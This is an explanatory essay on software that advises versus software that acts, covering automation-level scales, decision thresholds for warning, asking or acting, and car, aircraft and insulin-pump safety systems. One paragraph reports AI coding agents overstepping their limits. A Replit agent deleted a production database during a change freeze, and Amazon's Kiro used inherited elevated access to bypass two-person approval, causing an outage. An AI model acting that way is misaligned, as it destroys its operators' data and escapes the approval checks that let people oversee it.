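# Software that advises and software that acts: differences in design and accountability

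## What is the difference between advising on a decision and carrying it out?

Some software gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. A navigation app, for example, suggests a turn, and the driver decides whether to take it. Other software carries the decision out, as an automatic emergency brake does when it stops the car. Engineers have studied this difference since the 1970s, first in remotely operated undersea vehicles and later in aircraft, power stations and cars. It now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps.

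Software that advises on a decision may be nearly identical to software that carries it out. Suppose a fraud model estimates the probability that each card payment is fraudulent. At one bank, a payment that scores 0.92 appears with a flag on an analyst's screen and goes through unless the analyst stops it. At another bank, the same score from the same model blocks the payment unless someone lifts the block.

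The bank that flags payments has an *advisory system*, which informs or recommends, and whose output has no effect unless a person acts on it. The bank that blocks them has an *acting system*, whose output takes effect unless a person stops it. The *default outcome* is what happens if no one does anything. In this example, the payment goes through at the first bank and is refused at the second.

The 0.92 is the model's *confidence*, its estimate of the probability that its output is right. An *action threshold* is the probability above which a system warns, asks or acts, so a bank with a threshold of 0.90 would respond to this payment and a bank with a threshold of 0.95 would let it pass. Either bank can err by responding to a legitimate payment (a *false alarm*) or by failing to respond to a fraudulent one (a *miss*). A miss costs the two banks about the same, since both lose the stolen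 money. A false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time at the bank that flags payments, but at the bank that blocks them, a customer's card is declined at the till.

A bank can also divide the range of scores. It might pass payments under 0.30, block those over 0.95 and leave the rest to an analyst. *Deferral* means that a system leaves a case to a person. *Escalation* is the process that passes the case to someone with the authority, information and time to decide it. Deferral can happen without escalation, for instance when doubtful payments go into a queue that nobody reads.

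### Stages and levels of automation

Much of the research vocabulary comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. In the fraud example, the software collects the amount, place and device, turns them into a probability, picks "pay" or "block", and refuses blocked transactions. Both banks have fully automated the first two functions, but only the blocking bank has automated the refusal.

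There is also a ten-level scale for selecting and carrying out actions, based on one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea vehicles. Gawron (2019) reproduces the ten-level scale in *Automation in Aviation*, a report from the research organisation MITRE. The right-hand column below, which shows the default outcome, is not part of the published scale.

| Level | What the computer does | If nobody responds |
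|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Action goes ahead |
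| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Action goes ahead |

At level 4, the software recommends blocking a payment, and the analyst has to open the payments system to block it. At level 5, the analyst can click a button beside the recommendation to have the software block the payment. At level 6, the software tells the analyst that it will block the payment in ten minutes and shows a cancel button. At level 7, it blocks the payment and then notifies the analyst. At level 10, it blocks the payment without notifying the analyst, who has no way to intervene.

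Endsley and Kiris's shorter 1995 scale, which Gawron also describes, keeps most of this in five modes: no automation, decision support, action with the person's agreement, action that the person can only veto, and full automation.

### The default-outcome test

If the analyst goes to lunch, the level 5 system blocks nothing, while the level 6 system blocks every payment it has proposed to block, even though the two might differ on screen by only one word on a button. This difference is the main reason to sort systems first by their default outcome. Anyone can establish that outcome by leaving the system alone and watching, without judging how carefully a person thought before clicking. It also predicts what the system will do at night or in a backlog, when people are paying the least attention.

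The test needs a precisely named outcome. Suppose a bank's software freezes each payment it flags until an analyst reviews it. The software only advises on whether to reject the payment permanently, but it has already acted by freezing it, which can delay a customer's rent.

Some systems are hard to classify. If people accept a system's recommendations 99 times in 100, it is still advisory by the test, because nothing happens without a click. The objection that such a predictable click is a formality, and that the software is really deciding, has some merit. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the scrutiny the check was meant to provide. But the acceptance rate alone can't show whether this has happened, since a careless analyst and a careful analyst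 with an excellent model could both accept 99 per cent of recommendations. It seems better to record the acceptance rate separately than to relabel the system, because the advisory label still correctly predicts that nothing will happen when the analysts are away.

Software that acts unless a person vetoes it in time is acting rather than advising, however long the veto window is. The length of the window does affect whether the person can use the veto. If they need five minutes to notice the announcement and look into the payment, a two-minute window gives them no real veto, and the system behaves like level 7 with a short delay.

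The hardest of the unclear cases is a risk score that another organisation follows automatically. Suppose a company sells fraud scores, and a bank's own rule declines every payment that scores above 80. The company can truthfully say that its software only informs, and nobody at the bank handles the payment either. The test classifies the company's product alone as advisory, but the whole chain from score to refusal as acting. For design, the chain is the right unit because the customer is affected by its combined result. How the law classifies such a score is a separate matter. The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, made a similar point in 2012 when it criticised definitions that treat autonomy as a "widget or discrete component" instead of a capability of the larger system. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues quote the passage with approval in *The Seven Deadly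 Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013).

### The dispute over levels

Bradshaw and colleagues think the ten-level scale misleads designers because a single number combines two properties: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. A sizeable team of engineers directed them closely because a failure would have cost so much. Similarly, the two banks' models have equal ability but unequal freedom. Bradshaw and colleagues also think the levels lack a dependable order, because it is not always clear which of two actions is more autonomous.

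The Defense Science Board told the Department of Defense to stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and that the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and may change from moment to moment.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) also objects, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, that a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He would plot the two on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, since nobody has time to intervene, and riding a bicycle is the reverse. A surgical robot automates a good deal and still gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. A designer who relied on the single scale would have no reason to look for designs that provide both.

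Some practitioners tried using levels of automation and gave them up. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), quote an aviation working group's report on flight-deck automation. Several airlines had based their policies on a strict hierarchy of levels, but revised them after finding that pilots switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and other features separately, in combinations that do not form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

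Two human-factors researchers, Kaber and Endsley, have defended the scale against its critics. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), they argue that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers compare systematically how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance. They add that using levels doesn't require a system to stay at one level, and that anyone who automates a function has to choose how far to go anyway.

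It is less certain how well the levels predict human performance. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), rely on a pooled analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 studies had participants other than students. Wickens and colleagues accept that having so few real operators is a drawback, and they say the question is still open for complex workplaces.

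The critics are right that the scale should not be used to grade a whole product, but it is unclear whether the 2000 model recommended this. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that one system can automate all four functions at different levels, and the Defense Science Board made a similar point against them twelve years later. The scale works well enough for describing who does what in one function at one moment. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, describes roughly that use, with designers using levels early on to sketch which functions to hand over, then bringing in other methods as they build and test. In EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, however, Sheridan doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science, and expects it to remain mostly a matter of experience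 and trial and error.

The default-outcome test avoids the dispute about order because it gives a yes or no for each action without ranking them. It is also much cruder, because it doesn't distinguish actions by whether anyone is told about them afterwards, which is most of the difference between levels 7 to 10, or by whether anyone can reverse them.

### AI agents that do both

An AI agent may advise and act within the same minute. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each of five everyday tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 2.50 when the agent compared internship offers and 4.65 when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. All 20 objected that the agent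 had sent the email without a check, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the email.

The task with the highest stakes, picking out the final version of an assignment and checking that nothing was missing, scored only 2.40. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that students were troubled by an action that they could not undo and that another person would see, though they admit that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. The default outcome also fits the ratings, since the agent named a file and nothing reached the grader unless the student submitted it. Advice and action can easily mix. When asked to plan a two-day schedule, which sounds like a request for advice, the agent also saved a file to the student's folder, and eight of the 20 students said this surprised them.

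Some designers now decide for each action whether the software advises or acts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. Under its "assist" setting, the agent only answers questions and proposes actions, and under "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Under the default setting, "approve", the agent freely reads logs and edits files in the user's project folders, but it waits for the user's approval before it submits a workflow or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. Writes elsewhere in the home directory need approval because a stray one could change the agent's own permissions.

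*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier between acting freely and waiting for approval, in which the agent acts and sends the user a notice to read later. Its example is an email draft saved in the Drafts folder. Saving the draft is an action, but someone still has to send the email. None of these settings makes an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) says that designers choose whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the tool and on what reversing it would require.

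Single scales have nonetheless come back. Several 2026 works use five levels from Feng and colleagues, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places them in a line of graduated scales that began with Sheridan and Verplank, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses them to classify deployed agents.

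Two agents at the fourth level can have opposite default outcomes, because the approver's role is defined in different ways. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, an approver gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations, so a large payment waits for a person. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent needs the approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, so an agent that can make the payment does so without approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* partly addresses this by recording separately which actions need explicit approval and whether one approval also covers the actions after it.

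Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents with AI agents and found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model can fail differently in different deployments. Their cases also show why the default-outcome test must consider what the software can do, regardless of its instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug that same year, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Its change took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

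## How sure should a system be before it warns, asks or acts?

A bank that automatically blocks suspicious card payments has to choose an action threshold, the probability of fraud above which it blocks a payment. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose blocking a good payment costs the bank 60, mostly in support calls and customers who switch to another card, and missing a fraud costs 240. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, letting it through costs 240p on average and blocking it costs 60(1 − p). At p = 0.10, letting it through costs 24 and blocking it costs 54, so the bank should let it through. At p = 0.50, the costs are 120 and 30, so the bank should block it.

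The two costs are equal at p = 0.20, and the same reasoning works for any pair of costs. A system that can only act or do nothing should act when the probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which here is 60 / (60 + 240), or 0.20. Each cost is the difference between the wrong response and the right one in the same situation. Only their ratio matters, so a bank that doubled both figures would keep the same threshold.

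With a threshold of 0.20, the bank blocks some payments that are probably good. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that this can be rational, especially for large payments. In Elkan's example, refusing a good payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance plus the 2 per cent it would have earned. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the whole amount and forgoes a $20 benefit from stopping the criminal. The threshold is therefore about 0.34 for a $20 payment and under 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. A bank that used one threshold for every payment would be too strict with small ones or too lenient with large ones.

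### Asking as a third option

In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, added asking the user to the calculation. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes software that guesses what a user wants and can act, ask or do nothing. The expected value of each option changes in a straight line as the probability that the user wants the help rises from 0 to 1. Acting is bad at 0 and good at 1, and doing nothing is the reverse. The line for asking is usually flatter, because an unwanted question annoys people less than an unwanted action, while a question about something they do want wastes a little of their time.

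If asking is little enough trouble for the user, it has the highest expected value of the three options over some middle range of confidence. The ends of that range are the two thresholds, and the software should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them and act above the upper one.

Horvitz's LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook, estimated the probability that a user who opened a message would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was middling, LookOut asked the user. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, or showed the whole week if it couldn't work out the day. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for "yes" or "go away". If the user ignored the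 question, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Even when its confidence was highest, LookOut left the user to correct and save the appointment. By the default-outcome test, it therefore acted on the screen but only advised on what went into the calendar, so its wrong guesses did little harm.

Doctors already had a similar scheme. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and test if it is between the two.

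In the payment example, suppose an analyst who is always right can review a payment for 12. Letting a payment through costs less than 12 when p is below 0.05, and blocking it costs less than 12 when p is above 0.80. So the bank should let payments below 0.05 through, send those between 0.05 and 0.80 to the analyst, and block the rest. The analyst would now review a payment that scores 0.60, which the bank would have blocked without an analyst.

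The bank gains most from asking when it would otherwise find the choice hardest. At p = 0.20, blocking the payment and letting it through both cost 48, so a perfect review that costs 12 saves a net 36. At p = 0.02, letting the payment through costs only 4.80, so even a perfect review isn't worth 12.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. The agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its final choice, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. The researchers compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that kept asking until their confidence passed a set level. The tasks included guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. A fixed confidence level doesn't adjust for that difference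 unless someone retunes it. Across four types of task and several penalties for asking, the paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the analyst catches only a share c of the frauds but still never blocks a good payment, asking costs 12 + 240p(1 − c), because the bank pays for the review and still bears the loss from any fraud the analyst misses. The lower threshold becomes 0.05/c and the upper one 48/(300 − 240c).

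| Share of frauds the analyst catches | Ask when the probability is |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 to 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| 0.25 or less | Never |

The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one, because a careless review does the most damage when the payment is probably fraudulent. If the bank can't improve its reviews, it should block more payments automatically. At c = 0.25 the two thresholds meet at 0.20, which was the single threshold before the bank had an analyst. An analyst who approves everything without looking has a c of 0 and does nothing except add 12 to the cost of each payment.

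A fixed c is a simplification. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan criticises Pauker and Kassirer's model for assuming that a test has a fixed accuracy. Many medical tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Mungan shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing. An analyst who saw the model's score for each payment could likewise be stricter with one at 0.60 than with one at 0.10, so the ranges in the table are probably a little too narrow.

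### When fraud is rare

Suppose 1 per cent of payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of frauds but wrongly flags 5 per cent of good payments. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged payments are fraudulent.

| What the bank does with the 585 flagged payments | Total cost |
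|---|---|
| Lets them all through | 24,000 |
| Blocks them all | 32,100 |
| Sends them to an analyst who catches every fraud | 9,420 |
| Sends them to an analyst who catches 60 per cent of frauds | 18,060 |

Automatic blocking costs more here than having no detector, since 15 per cent is below the 20 per cent threshold. Blocking would break even only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 3.6 per cent of good payments. The same flags are well worth having an analyst review at 12 each, so a detector can be good enough to advise but not to act. If the detector also scored each payment, the bank could block the few with the highest scores and review the others.

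Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that often only a small share of a detector's warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the collision alerts may be false.

Rarity doesn't change the 0.20 threshold. If a score is a true probability of fraud, it already reflects how rare fraud is. But developers often train a model on data with a much higher share of fraud than real traffic has, which makes the scores too high. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them. If half of the training payments were fraudulent and only 1 per cent of real ones are, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 0.08. The bank should review that payment, though the raw score seems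 to justify blocking it. LookOut's training messages were also half relevant and half irrelevant. If one real email in ten concerned a meeting, an uncorrected score of 0.90 would correspond to a probability of 0.50.

### Reversibility, delay and volume

An action that is easy to undo needs less certainty. Suppose the bank texts the customer about each blocked payment and lifts a mistaken block within a minute. This cuts the cost of a false alarm from 60 to 15. Without an analyst, the threshold falls from 0.20 to about 0.06. With a perfect analyst, the upper threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.20, and the lower one stays at 0.05 because it depends only on the costs of a review and a miss. The bank now has little reason to pay for reviews, since customers catch the mistaken blocks.

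Software should be surer before it does something that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database. If a wrong action costs 1,200 and the other figures stay the same, the software should be 99 per cent sure before it skips the review. A miss can also be partly reversible. If the bank can recover half of the money from a fraud, the cost of a miss falls to 120 and the threshold for acting when no analyst is available rises to 0.33.

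Recent work on AI agents explicitly accounts for the burden of undoing actions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's analysis to four options: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. The formula subtracts separate penalties for interrupting, for questioning, for lost privacy, and for wrong actions and rolling them back. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that predicts each option's chance of success, burden of interaction and risk of a critical error, then picks the option with the best total. It learns from trial runs of each option from the same starting point. Because the outcomes partly depend on chance, a single run of each can rank them wrongly.

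Delay makes asking more expensive. While a payment waits for an analyst, the bank either holds it, which inconveniences good customers, or lets it through and risks losing the money before the analyst looks. If holding a payment adds 12 to the cost of each review, the asking range shrinks to between 0.10 and 0.60. If the bank lets the payment through, c falls instead.

Waiting can also make a prediction more accurate. Colcombe (2006) observes in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* that a collision alert could be almost perfectly accurate if it sounded just before the crash, but the pilot would have no time to turn. A useful alert has to sound while the aircraft's paths are still uncertain, so it will sometimes be wrong.

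The harm done by unwanted help and by missed help also changes from moment to moment. In Horvitz's analysis, the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long emails before they wanted to open the calendar, and so had LookOut wait longer before offering help with them. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, adds that missed help does more harm near a deadline and that unwanted help does less once someone is visibly stuck. The study's own system gives both harms fixed weights, partly because a task's length isn't known in advance.

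The alert threshold should depend partly on how much people have time to review. If the bank's analysts can review 300 payments a day and the detector flags 585, some will go unreviewed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) chooses the threshold that maximises the benefit of detection, minus the costs of false alarms and reviews, without exceeding the analysts' capacity. This has the same effect as raising the cost of a review until the analysts can handle the queue. If that cost rose from 12 to 24, a perfect analyst would see nothing below 0.10. In the paper's model, the software acts by itself on alerts that nobody reviews, whereas a bank with the same queue might let unreviewed payments through.

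An individual user's attention is limited too. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) capped the number of questions that AI agents could ask simulated customers in shopping and customer-service tasks. They counted each question as 1 to 3 units of attention, with more for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking, such as asking a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean. Without a cap, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Caps of one to three questions reduced the attention used by 36 to 73 per cent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task score.

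Whether that is a good trade depends on how much people value their attention, so Zhang and colleagues also calculate the value at which a user would be indifferent. The models that asked most often didn't gain the most from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any of the other models.

### Setting an alarm for the person who hears it

So far the analyst's accuracy has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends partly on how many flags the detector sends. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this for factories, aircraft and power stations, where an alarm alerts an operator, who checks the evidence and decides what to do. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm and the operator as two imperfect detectors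 using partly the same evidence, and showed that this threshold was not the best for the two together. They concluded that designers could greatly improve the whole system by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. At the setting above, the detector sends 585 flags, including 90 frauds, and a hurried analyst who recognises 60 per cent of those frauds stops 54. A stricter setting might flag only 75 frauds and 1 per cent of good payments, for a total of 174 flags. If the extra time per flag lets the analyst recognise 80 per cent of the frauds, they stop 60. The bank then stops six more frauds with less than a third of the reviews, even though the detector finds fewer.

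This example favours a stricter alarm, and Wickens and Colcombe draw a similar lesson from Sorkin and Woods, that an alarm and a person together may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are fairly infrequent. But Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments partly favour an alarm that sounds more readily. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a traffic display, with an alert that was right about 75 per cent of the time. In one experiment the alert was set to produce 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and in the other, 4 misses and 16 false alarms. With the second setting, the pilots judged conflicts more accurately and steered better, although they complied less with the alert. One explanation is that they could safely ignore the display while the alert was silent.

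The evidence on steering is mixed. Colcombe's dissertation, which reports four experiments with the same kind of display, found that more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks. Also, about half the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments were on a conflicting course, whereas real conflicts are rare. At the rates in the payment example, lowering the threshold would add far more than six false alarms. These results support Sorkin and Woods's advice to test the alarm and the person together, but they don't establish a general rule about which way to move the threshold.

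It also matters how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the software's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. People who allowed for the repetition perfectly would always add something to the AI's judgement, but if they don't, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with them. When the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. For the bank, this suggests that an analyst who rereads the amount, place and device may add little to a model that has already used them, while one who phones the customer gets new evidence.

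### Can anyone state the costs?

All these calculations need a figure for the harm each error does, and a sceptic can object that nobody knows it. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast cancer radiotherapy, says that in most applications the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown and impossible to measure. The figure of 60 for a blocked payment is open to the same objection, because it includes a guess about how many customers will leave and may leave out the embarrassment of someone whose card fails in a shop.

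The usual reply is that anyone who sets a threshold has already judged how bad each kind of error is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way. Similarly, a bank that blocks payments when the probability of fraud is above 0.90 and has no reviewers is treating a blocked good payment as nine times as bad as a missed fraud. Horvitz made the same point about LookOut, which let users set the two thresholds directly or state how much they valued each outcome.

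The reply is correct, but the ratio is easy to misread when the system can also ask for a review. In the payment example with a perfect analyst, the bank blocks above 0.80. Taken alone, that threshold implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, when the bank's actual costs are the other way round. The threshold is high because the bank can ask the analyst instead of blocking. Working out the implied costs therefore requires both thresholds and the cost of a review. For example, a bank might pass payments under 0.30, block those over 0.95 and have a perfect analyst review the rest at 12 each. Those thresholds imply that a blocked good payment costs 240 and a missed fraud costs 40.

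A threshold can also imply a ratio that nobody chose. The 0.90 might be a supplier's default setting, or the level at which the queue became manageable. The ratio is still useful, because a manager who can't put a price on a wrongly declined card may be able to say whether it is nine times as bad as a missed fraud.

The bank doesn't need an exact figure either. If its managers agree only that a miss is between two and eight times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold without a reviewer lies between 0.11 and 0.33. They can let through payments that score below 0.11 and block those that score above 0.33. Medical researchers use ranges in a similar way. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* judges a model on thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 for sending a sample to an expert, which correspond to treating a missed cancer as 19 to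 about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) provides scores that average a model's avoidable losses over such a range, so that implausible weightings of the two errors don't affect the result.

Users know best how much an interruption disrupts them, but Meyer and Sheridan doubt that letting users set the threshold avoids the problem. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, they found that users react strongly to false alarms and have difficulty collecting the information they need to choose well. A user who turns down an alarm after three false alerts in a morning may not know how many real events it will now miss.

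Weighing the harm of each kind of error also helps little if the system's probabilities are wrong. Fu and colleagues tested rules for when an assistant should offer help, using a model whose probabilities they had not yet corrected. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the assistant caught 92 per cent of the occasions for help, and about 28 per cent of its offers were false alarms. With a threshold calculated from the harm of each kind of error, it caught only 39 per cent, and about 40 per cent of its offers were false alarms. Fu and colleagues blame poor calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence did not match how often it was right. They then trained the model to give better probabilities and adjusted its threshold to the estimated need for help. The assistant now caught 99 per cent of the occasions, with 23 per cent false alarms, although the training may have improved the model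 in other ways too.

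## How do warnings and automatic interventions differ in cars, aircraft and insulin pumps?

A warning leaves the response to a person, while an automatic intervention responds by itself. Both can use the same kind of information. A car's collision warning and its automatic brake can use the same camera and radar. In aircraft, terrain warnings and automatic recovery systems both compare the flight path with a map of the ground. Glucose alarms and automated insulin pumps can read the same sensor under the skin.

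| System | When it responds | What a false activation does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-collision warning | A few seconds before a crash | Annoys or startles the driver | Ignore it |
| Automatic emergency braking | In the last second or two | Slows the car, perhaps with traffic close behind | In many cars, steer or accelerate to cancel it |
| Terrain warning | Up to about a minute before impact | Distracts the pilots or prompts a needless climb | Ignore it |
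| Auto GCAS (fighter jets) | At the last instant | Interrupts the flight with a roll and a hard climb | Override it |
| TCAS (mid-air collisions) | About 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach | Prompts a needless climb or descent | Disobey only if obeying would be unsafe |
| Low-glucose alarm | When glucose is low or about to be | Wakes or interrupts the wearer | Ignore it, eat sugar or check with a finger-prick |
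| Automated insulin delivery | Every few minutes, from a forecast | Gives too much or too little insulin | Pause it or switch it off |

### Cars

Forward-collision warning alerts a driver who is closing too fast on something ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

A warning has to come earlier than automatic braking because a driver needs time to react. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h approaches a stopped one, and its brakes can slow it at 0.8 g (0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity). It needs about 31 metres to stop, so software that brakes by itself can wait until 1.4 seconds before the cars would collide. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard needs the warning at about 65 metres, or 2.9 seconds before the collision. A driver who brakes at only 0.4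 g needs it 4.3 seconds before.

In those extra seconds, the car ahead may turn off or the driver may change lanes, so many situations that justify a warning end harmlessly. But few drivers who intend to avoid a stopped car have still done nothing 1.4 seconds before reaching it. A false warning is usually just annoying, while sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash, so by the threshold formula automatic braking should require stronger evidence than a warning.

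The US rule for both functions is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must warn the driver and then brake in time to avoid touching a vehicle ahead. The test speeds go up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes at about 0.4 g one second after the warning. The pedestrian tests go up to 65 km/h, and some take place in the dark. In one, a child-sized mannequin comes out from behind parked cars. The standard requires both a warning and braking for pedestrians but doesn't fix their order, perhaps because someone can step into the road too late for a warning to help.

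Two further tests check for false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart in the other. A car can give a false warning and still pass, but it fails if the software adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver, which would slow the car by about 9 km/h in one second.

These two scenarios can't show how often a car will brake for no reason in ordinary driving. They take place on a straight, dry track in daylight, and the standard excludes overhead signs and bridges from the test area. The no-contact requirement also pushes designers towards earlier braking. In the example above, a car at 40 km/h could wait until 0.7 seconds before the crash, but a car at 80 km/h would have to brake 1.4 seconds before it, when the evidence of a collision is weaker. This gives some support to carmakers'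 prediction, reported in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024), that the standard will cause more false braking.

Almost all new light vehicles in the US already have automatic braking, because 20 carmakers pledged in 2016 to fit it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, describes the pledge's requirements in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system only had to slow the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. IIHS adds that many current systems perform much better.

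Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031. The agency explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false braking. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. A court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

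Field results suggest that automatic braking prevents more crashes than a warning alone. In a 2017 study for IIHS, Jessica Cicchino found 27 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars with only a warning, and 50 per cent fewer among cars with a warning and automatic braking. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and people who paid extra for the equipment may have driven differently. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites an IIHS estimate that pedestrian braking prevents 25 to 27 per cent of pedestrian crashes. NHTSA expects the new standard to save at least 362 lives a year.

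FMVSS 127 gives drivers less control over automatic braking than over the warning. Carmakers may let drivers adjust the warning, as long as the car meets the standard in every setting. They cannot offer a switch that turns automatic braking off, except in police vehicles. The braking may still turn off in a few situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode, but it normally comes back on when the driver restarts the car.

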